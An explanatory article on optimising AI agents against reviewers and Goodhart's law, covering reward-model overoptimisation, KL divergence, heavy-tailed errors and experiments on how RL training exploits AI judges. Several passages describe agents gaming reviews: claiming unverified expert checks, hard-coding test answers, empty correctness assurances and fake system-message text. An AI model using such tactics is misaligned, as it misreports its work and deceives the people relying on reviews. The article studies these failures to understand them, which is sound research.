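# Optimising AI agents against one review process, and whether the gains hold with other reviewers

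## What it means to optimise an agent against a review

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as web search or a code editor. Few people have time to check everything an agent produces, so developers and users rely on a review process, which is any procedure that takes the agent's work and returns a score, a verdict or a critique. Optimising an agent against a review means changing the agent, or choosing among its outputs, to get a better review. This often improves the work, but it also tends to raise the score by more than the work improves, and that extra gain may or may not hold with a different reviewer.

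Suppose a housing association wants to know whether heat pumps would suit its older blocks of flats. It asks an agent for a research report, and another language model, prompted with a list of criteria, scores the report out of 100. The first draft gets 62. The agent reads the critique, revises and resubmits, and after five rounds the score is 91. Some of the changes are real improvements, such as correcting a wrong figure for running costs and adding a comparison with district heating. But the agent has also made the summary more confident than the evidence allows and repeated the wording of the criteria in the section headings. The association then gives the report to a heating engineer who wasn't involved in the revisions. She gives credit for the corrected figure, and the headings don't affect her opinion. The confident summary does impress her, because she has only one afternoon and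 cannot check every source.

The reviewer in the revision loop was an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. It could also have been a person, a test suite that runs the agent's code and reports which checks pass, or a reward model, which is trained on preference data to predict which output people would prefer. Many developers use a mixture of these.

### How verdicts reach the work

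The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The agent writes n candidate reports, the reviewer scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model in training, called the policy, produces an output, the reviewer gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. People cannot score outputs fast enough for this, so developers who want to use human judgement usually collect comparisons from annotators, train a reward model on them, and use that model to score the outputs. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

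Training on preference pairs does not require a separate reward model. The developer takes pairs of outputs in which a reviewer preferred one to the other, and adjusts the policy directly to make the preferred output more probable relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) groups these methods together. The reviewer is still whoever labelled the pairs.

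Automated prompt search changes the agent's instructions without changing its weights. A program generates variants of the prompt, runs the agent with each one on a batch of tasks, and keeps the one that scores best. Revision after critique, the method used in the heat-pump case, improves a single piece of output. The agent receives the reviewer's comments and rewrites the output until the score is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

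Choosing between training recipes can also optimise a model against a review, though this is easier to overlook. A company trains several versions of a model with different data or settings, compares them using some reviewer, and releases the winner. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), calls this outer-loop selection. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 9* of his 2026 course on RLHF. The team behind the open model Olmo 3 released the saved version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning, whereas a team that put more trust in AI judges would have released one of the versions that did best on the chat benchmarks they scored.

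A developer can combine these routes, for example by training a model against an AI judge, tuning its prompt against the same judge and then letting it revise its work using that judge's comments. Optimisation pressure is the general term for how strongly these methods select for high-scoring work.

### Goodhart's law

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable under such pressure is older than modern machine learning. Around 1970 the Bank of England had found a seemingly stable statistical relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. It argued from this that interest rates alone could restrain money growth, without direct limits on bank lending. The British authorities changed their policy accordingly in 1971, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, thought this was partly because the new rules encouraged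 banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, which changed the behaviour that the statistics summarised.

Goodhart (1984) remarked, half as a joke, that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, is a reprint of one written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

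The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and Lambert credits Hoskin with the sentence itself.

Goodhart's version fits agents better than Strathern's. A review score is useful because high scores and good reports tend to go together among ordinary reports, and optimising for the score puts pressure on that statistical regularity. Strathern's sentence makes the failure sound total, but the engineer's report did get better. We can't tell from either version how much of a score would hold up, or under whose review, so the heat-pump case needs some numbers.

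### Quality, inflation and the two reviewers

True quality is what the review is meant to measure, which here is how well the report helps the association decide. Usually nobody can observe it directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes this limitation in its mathematical model, where human preferences follow an unobserved "gold" reward and training must use a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons.

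Experimenters therefore need a stand-in, such as an answer key or a trusted reference evaluator. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of outputs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the large model's score counted as the truth. A reference of this kind is called a gold evaluator. It makes true quality cheap to measure, but it may have errors of its own, and what it shows about human judgement depends on how closely it resembles human judgement.

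The training reviewer is the one whose verdicts are used in the optimisation, whether through training, selection or revision. A held-out reviewer is one whose verdicts are not used. For the heat-pump report, the AI judge was the training reviewer and the engineer was a held-out reviewer. She would no longer be held out if the agent revised the report again in response to her comments.

Suppose the engineer also scores the first draft, and a panel of specialists then spends a month checking every claim in both versions. The figures are invented, and all three rows use the same scale.

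| | First draft | Final draft | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (training reviewer) | 62 | 91 | 29 |
| Engineer (held-out reviewer) | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Specialist panel (true quality) | 60 | 70 | 10 |

Inflation is the part of a rise in score that does not come from a rise in true quality. It is 29 − 10 = 19 points for the AI judge and 18 − 10 = 8 points for the engineer. The engineer's 8 points come from a shared error, which is a mistake in judging that two reviewers have in common. Both gave too much credit for the confident summary. In this simplified example, the judge's other 11 points come from a private error, one that the engineer does not make. The judge gave too much credit for headings that echo its criteria.

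Subtractions like these require scores on a common scale, which real reviewers' scores seldom share. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, then rescale them before comparing the proxy with the gold evaluator. Converting between a human engineer's scores and an AI judge's is much rougher.

Lambert distinguishes inflation from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the reviewer's score, even on fresh examples, but a higher score no longer indicates progress towards the goal. Testing on new tasks with the same reviewer will therefore not expose inflation, but testing with a different reviewer might. Lambert describes one such test, designed by the AI company Anthropic, which splits the preference data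 in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimises the policy against one of them and scores it with both. The two reward models probably share many errors, since both learn from the same kind of data, and the test will not detect the errors they share.

For reviews that return only a pass or a fail, the basic measure of error is the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong or bad outputs that the reviewer accepts as good. Say the association receives 100 reports, 80 of them bad, and its AI judge passes 8 of the bad ones. The false-positive rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. The share of accepted reports that are bad is a different measure. If the judge also passes 18 of the 20 good reports, then 8 of the 26 it accepts are bad, or about 31%. The false-positive rate also depends on which bad reports come in. A judge that catches careless mistakes may still pass a bad report that has been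 revised five times against that same judge.

### How far training has moved a model

For best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates roughly measures the optimisation pressure. When training changes the weights, there is no such count, so researchers commonly measure how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Take an answer that the trained model has written, and work out how probable it was under the trained model and under the starting model. Subtract the logarithm of the starting model's probability from the logarithm of the trained model's, then average the result over many such answers. In symbols, with π for the trained model and π₀ for the starting one:

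D(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y written by π, of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero. If every answer the trained model writes is eight times as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that in practice you calculate it by generating text, scoring it under both models and subtracting. Lambert's *Q&A 2* also describes it as the extra length needed to encode one model's text with a code built for the other. The divergence from A to B generally differs from the divergence from B to A, so it isn't strictly a distance, though people in the field often call it one.

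Researchers can put best-of-n on the same scale with the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be far below it. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, selection can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however many samples the developer draws, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

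KL divergence has a more serious limit. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is a fair measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. They point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising any score, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Standard RLHF also uses KL divergence to keep the policy near the starting model, by training it to maximise its reward minus a penalty proportional to the divergence. This penalty is becoming less common for agents. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without it. Their developers can still measure the divergence, but the training objective does not limit it.

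### What can carry over to a second reviewer

Whether a gain "transfers" is ambiguous, because real quality, an inflated score and the agent's habit of working for the score can each carry over without the others.

Quality is a property of the work. The corrected running-cost figure is correct whoever reads it, although a careless reviewer may give no credit for it. Finding out whether quality has risen means comparing the work before and after optimisation against an answer key or a gold evaluator. A held-out score is not enough, and from the engineer's 18 points alone the association could not tell whether the report had become better or only more persuasive. Even a flat held-out score is hard to interpret, since inflation can offset an equal fall in quality.

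An inflated score carries over to a second reviewer to the extent that the two reviewers share errors. Measuring how much carries over requires the held-out reviewer's scores and a measure of true quality for the same pieces of work, so that the rise in scores can be compared with the rise in quality. The result holds for that pair of reviewers and may not hold for another. If the association had sent the report to a statistician who distrusts confident summaries, the 8 points might have been zero.

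Working for the score is a habit of the agent, so re-reading a finished report cannot measure it. An agent that has learned that confident summaries score well may keep writing them for a reader who marks them down. It may also look for whatever the new reader rewards. Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a general tendency of this kind, where the AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He offers the idea as speculation, and suspects a patchwork of learned habits more than a single coherent goal.

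Researchers can test for the habit by giving the agent new tasks, with either no reviewer or one that has different weaknesses, and recording its behaviour, for example whether it mentions the gaps it knows about or writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Scores are weak evidence of the habit. In Greenblatt's experience, a reviewer's rating of an agent-run project can track its actual progress poorly. An agent can also try to raise its score with the new reviewer and fail, so the score stays flat even though the habit has fully carried over.

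The optimisation method determines where such a habit could be stored. Best-of-n sampling from a fixed model creates no new habit, even if the winning report is inflated. Revision after critique can leave one only in the agent's notes and working context. Prompt search can leave one only in the agent's instructions, which a person can at least read. Reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs write the habit into the weights, so the model carries it into every later task. A developer choosing between methods can pick a model that already has the habit, because the habit raised its scores.

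## Why a score stops tracking quality once work is selected by it

In the heat-pump case, the AI judge's score rose by 29 points while true quality rose by 10. Gaps like this have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can affect the same report.

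### The four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism requires only ordinary mistakes in judging. Suppose the agent writes twenty reports and the association keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but the judge probably also scored it too generously, because a generous mistake helps a report win. This happens even if the judge's mistakes average zero over all twenty reports. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

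In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes work outside the range where the reviewer was reliable. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length, having seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. If longer answers were always better in the data a reward model learned from, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, because it learned too simple a rule from too narrow a range of examples. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the relation between score and quality can itself change at some boundary. For example, an AI judge might check every citation in a ten-page report, but only a fraction of those in a report too long for it to read at once.

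The causal mechanism appears when someone changes a feature that accompanies good work but does not cause it. Thorough researchers read a lot, so their reports tend to have both long reference lists and good analysis. If a developer therefore instructs the agent to cite at least forty sources, the lists get longer but the analysis does not improve. Picking reports that already had long lists would have worked better, because those lists came from reading. In the crudest version that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, a teacher changes the students' marks, which does not help them learn.

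The adversarial mechanism involves a second party with its own aims. The best-known form is named after a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Training against a review creates a similar incentive, because the developer rewards the score and the agent may find a way to raise it without improving the work. A research agent might add a note claiming that an independent expert has verified every figure. A coding agent might recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

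Regressional and extremal effects can occur even when a developer only chooses among finished outputs. Causal effects require someone to change how the work is produced, and adversarial effects require an agent whose aims differ from the developer's.

### The best of a hundred

To calculate the size of the regressional effect, we assume that each report's score is the sum of its quality and the judge's error. We also assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

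The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best-scoring of 100 reports has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The score is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that report's score. Its expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and error inflates its score by the same amount on average.

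Selection was still worthwhile, since a report picked at random has an expected quality of 0. A judge that made no mistakes would have found a report with a quality of 2.51.

When the two variances differ, the split follows them. Gao and colleagues give the rule, which for means of zero is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Quality accounts for only a quarter of the winning score when the error variance is 3, but four-fifths when it is ¼. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the error variance to the extent that their errors differ.

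*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional mechanism as the easiest to beat, with Bayesian reasoning as the remedy. In this model, that means using the formula to discount every score. The discount corrects expectations of quality, but it can change the ranking only if the judge is more reliable on some reports than on others. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected quality of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5, so the report with the lower score is the better choice.

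Rescoring the winner with the same judge helps only if the judge's errors vary randomly between readings. In that case, the second score would average about 1.77. If the judge repeats the same errors, the second score will be about 3.55 again.

### When an error can be enormous

The reassuring result above depends on normal distributions, which make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one report in 1,000 contains something that inflates the judge's score enormously, and that these errors vary so widely in size that the report with the largest one always wins. The errors are unrelated to quality, so reports that win this way are, on average, no better than the rest.

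| Candidates | Winning score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, with the rare errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The last column is the quality under normal errors multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the chance that none of the n candidates contains a rare error. With 10 candidates, rare errors barely change the result. By 1,000, the extra candidates have lowered quality, and by 10,000, selection no longer improves it at all. A developer who tested this judge on 200 ordinary reports would have an 82% chance of seeing no such error.

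Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They consider work that is accepted only when its score passes a threshold, with errors in the score that are independent of quality. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/x³ does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of accepted work back to what it was with no selection, because nearly every score that high comes from one huge error. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

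Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to the starting model, in the hope that it will stay where the reward model is accurate. The penalty can fail completely if the rewards of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target reward, however high, and any divergence from the starting model, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence.

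If rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward substantially while diverging little from the starting model, by behaving normally almost all the time. Suppose the starting model's outputs exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a billion exceeds 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a hundred, and otherwise does exactly what the starting model does, raises the average reward by at least 10 or so. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats because the policy differs so rarely. Producing outputs worth more than a million one time in 100,000 would bring a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in either case.

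A policy like this would look almost unchanged and earn an enormous average reward, but its work would be no better. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training might never find it. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together in an ordinary run with a KL penalty.

Their measurements are also fairly reassuring. They scored random strings of tokens with two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with high rewards. The best was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence, for an average gain in reward of about 0.02. From this evidence about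 the tails of the reward, they infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. They could not search every possible string, and future reward models may differ.

### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues had already measured what happens to quality as optimisation proceeds. Their gold evaluator had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the smaller proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a policy against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the results:

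best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, which is 0 before any optimisation, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises and β sets how soon the losses overtake the gains.

The square root is a natural choice because the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n. With independent normal errors, both score and quality would therefore rise almost linearly with d, the square root of the divergence. The β term measures how far the gold score departs from that line.

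For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. Beyond that, comparing more candidates makes the chosen answer worse. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently. Gao and colleagues note that this curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

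Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and for reinforcement learning the same value of α fitted every size. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect, but this evidence is weak because only two sizes were tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was similar.

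In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve of gold score against divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also relate the curves to the four mechanisms. If independent normal error were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but it did not. They attribute most of the β term to extremal effects, as optimised outputs moved away from the reward model's training data. The gold score also rose more slowly than the proxy score at first, which they attribute to regressional effects. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and caution that the curves may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies.

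The curves may also fail to carry over to human judgement, because reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct training on preference pairs. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The experiments also tested whether answer length caused the decline in quality. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

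*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges prompted, but not trained, to grade mathematics are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes an answer. Writing M for the number of comparisons and K for the divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

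√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms limits the improvement. If the divergence budget K is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the developer has information about preferences that the policy isn't using. If K is above log M, the comparisons cannot support any further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%.

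The experiments used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number of candidates up to 8,192. With noiseless labels, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth. The experiments have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on policies whose weights training has changed.

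A developer can also collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, and the regressional part of the loss remains. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, neither of which they tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise interprets their analysis as showing that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

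### A geometric account and a rule for stopping

The fitted curves describe the rise and fall but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for small environments that can be specified completely, such as a grid where an agent moves from square to square.

A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Plotted as points, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward increases steadily in one direction through this solid, and the true reward in another. The angle between the two directions measures how much the proxy differs from the true reward. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, moving a policy through the interior in the proxy direction also raises its true reward. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move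 along that face to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

A simplified version with two activities shows when the score stops tracking quality. Suppose an agent spends a share c of its available time checking figures and a share p on polish, so c + p cannot exceed 1. The judge's score is c + 2p, and true quality is 2c + p. The agent starts with c and p both at 0.2 and always adjusts them in the direction that raises the score fastest.

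| | Checking | Polish | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time runs out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Highest score | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

While the agent has spare time, it does more polishing and more checking, and the work improves. Once the spare time is used up, more polishing means less checking, so the score keeps rising while quality falls, even though the judge's criteria haven't changed.

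The early-stopping rule relies on the proxy rising more slowly after each change of direction. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops the agent once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Past that point, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would be falling, and it might be the true one. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees, so sin θ is 0.6. The steepest rate is √5, about 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. Trading checking for polish raises the score at a rate of only 0.71, so the rule stops the agent when its time runs out, with quality at 1.4.

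Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on thousands of small environments with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Since the proxies were blends of random rewards, we can't infer from this figure how often real reviewers mislead. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule must be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising.

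The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer sets the limit on the angle too low. A trusted but expensive evaluation could be used to estimate the angle. Computing a policy's position in a large environment is harder, and approximating it from sampled runs may take a lot of compute and give noisy results. For an agent that writes reports, the rule is more useful as a warning to be more suspicious of gains in score once further optimisation brings much smaller ones than it did at first.

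### When the score goes on tracking quality

Goodhart's law has exceptions, and some are large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and adds a benign form. Its definitions describe what happens as the threshold for accepting work rises towards its limit.

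| Outcome | Quality of the accepted work | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality, light-tailed independent errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the score's correlation with it fades to zero | Normal quality and errors, with quality varying more |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | Light-tailed quality, heavy-tailed independent errors |
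| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst work |

In the best-of-a-hundred model, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all reports but about 0.29 among the fewer than one in a hundred that score above 3.5. This drop is benign because the average quality of those high-scoring reports is still high. A developer who asks experts to rank only the finalists may therefore find that the experts' rankings barely agree with the judge's, even though the judge chose the finalists well.

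For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi show what happens when quality and error are related. With a for the variance of quality, b for the variance of error and c for their covariance, the average quality of work scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If quality varies more than error, a + c is always positive, and stricter selection always yields better work. Otherwise, it may not. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 describe a judge that makes large errors and tends to favour poor work. The multiplier is then −0.25, so higher scores go with worse work, even without heavy tails.

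The strong case combines heavy tails with errors that are largest when quality is low. In one example, quality averages 1 across all outputs but only about 0.0025 among those scoring above 20. In examples of this kind, average quality falls faster when the tails are lighter, so how low it will fall can't be predicted from tail weight alone.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Under their theorem, quality should be able to keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model may have features that people actively dislike. They also allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

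Selecting work by score can fail to find the best work even when the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that makes normally distributed errors on middling work and none on very good or very bad work. If the spread of those errors is large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling work, however strict the selection.

A developer can rule out enormous errors in a score by limiting its range, but this has a drawback where quality itself is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Limiting the range also does not make errors independent of quality. For that, Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose mistakes are unrelated to human preferences, so that an output with an undeserved high score is no worse than any other, though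 they leave open whether anyone can build one.

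## How training finds the errors of one particular judge

A real judge makes particular mistakes, whereas the statistical models treat its errors as draws from a distribution. One judge might accept any answer that claims to be correct, while another gives credit for points that an answer only implies. A policy trained against a judge exploits some of its mistakes but not others. Several experiments from 2026 examine which mistakes training finds, how quickly, and how much harm those mistakes do.

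### How an accepted mistake becomes a habit

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

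Suppose a policy attempts a hard maths problem eight times. Seven attempts are honest but wrong, and the judge rejects them. The eighth contains no mathematics, only an assurance that the answer is correct, and the judge accepts it. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, the eight scores have an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The empty assurance gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each honest attempt gets about −0.35.

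The update therefore makes empty assurances more common and honest attempts rarer. On later problems the policy writes a few more assurances, the judge accepts some of them, and each acceptance makes the next one more likely. The algorithm reinforces an answer that was rewarded by mistake in the same way as a good answer.

This process can start only if the policy happens to produce an answer that the judge wrongly accepts, so weaknesses the policy never triggers have no effect on training.

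### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, such as an empty assurance. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the product of the two, and multiplying it by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

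In one run with 256 answers per step, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers claimed special authority for their correctness, and the judge accepted 61% of these. Another 0.59% said that a proof existed without giving one, and the judge accepted 90% of those.

claims of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step

missing proofs: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewards per step

The missing proofs fooled the judge more reliably, but the claims of authority earned more than twice as many rewards. The policy exploited these claims first, starting at step 60.

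To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, not used in training, recorded which answers were actually correct. The study covers 14 kinds of exploit known from earlier work, including stray punctuation, gibberish, text made to look like a system message, and phrases that introduce reasoning but are followed by none.

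Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers were exploits of these kinds. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploits. They created three starting policies this way. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let the propensity to produce each kind of exploit vary independently of the judge's false-positive rate.

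The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four of the judges were used in 24 runs, with half the runs on hard problems and half on easy ones. Nine runs, all on hard problems, used the other three judges to test the predictions on new judges. The last three runs were controls that started from a policy with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

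The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it had neither.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The number of steps before that point was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before exploitation begins. The exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then.

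The false-positive rate predicts which patterns get exploited better than the count of six in 12 suggests. Another measure is how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where guessing would score 50%. Over the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure scored 97%, the false-positive rate 94% and propensity 85%. The judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers scored 38%, worse than guessing.

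Planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect in real data. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds of exploit, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited first, while either the false-positive rate or propensity predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the range of steps predicted in advance, though always earlier than the central prediction.

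### Why the exploits spread only on hard problems

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, patterns never spread, even with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step.

The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates the advantage. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

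√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, which gave an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A successful exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on the policy on hard problems as on easy ones.

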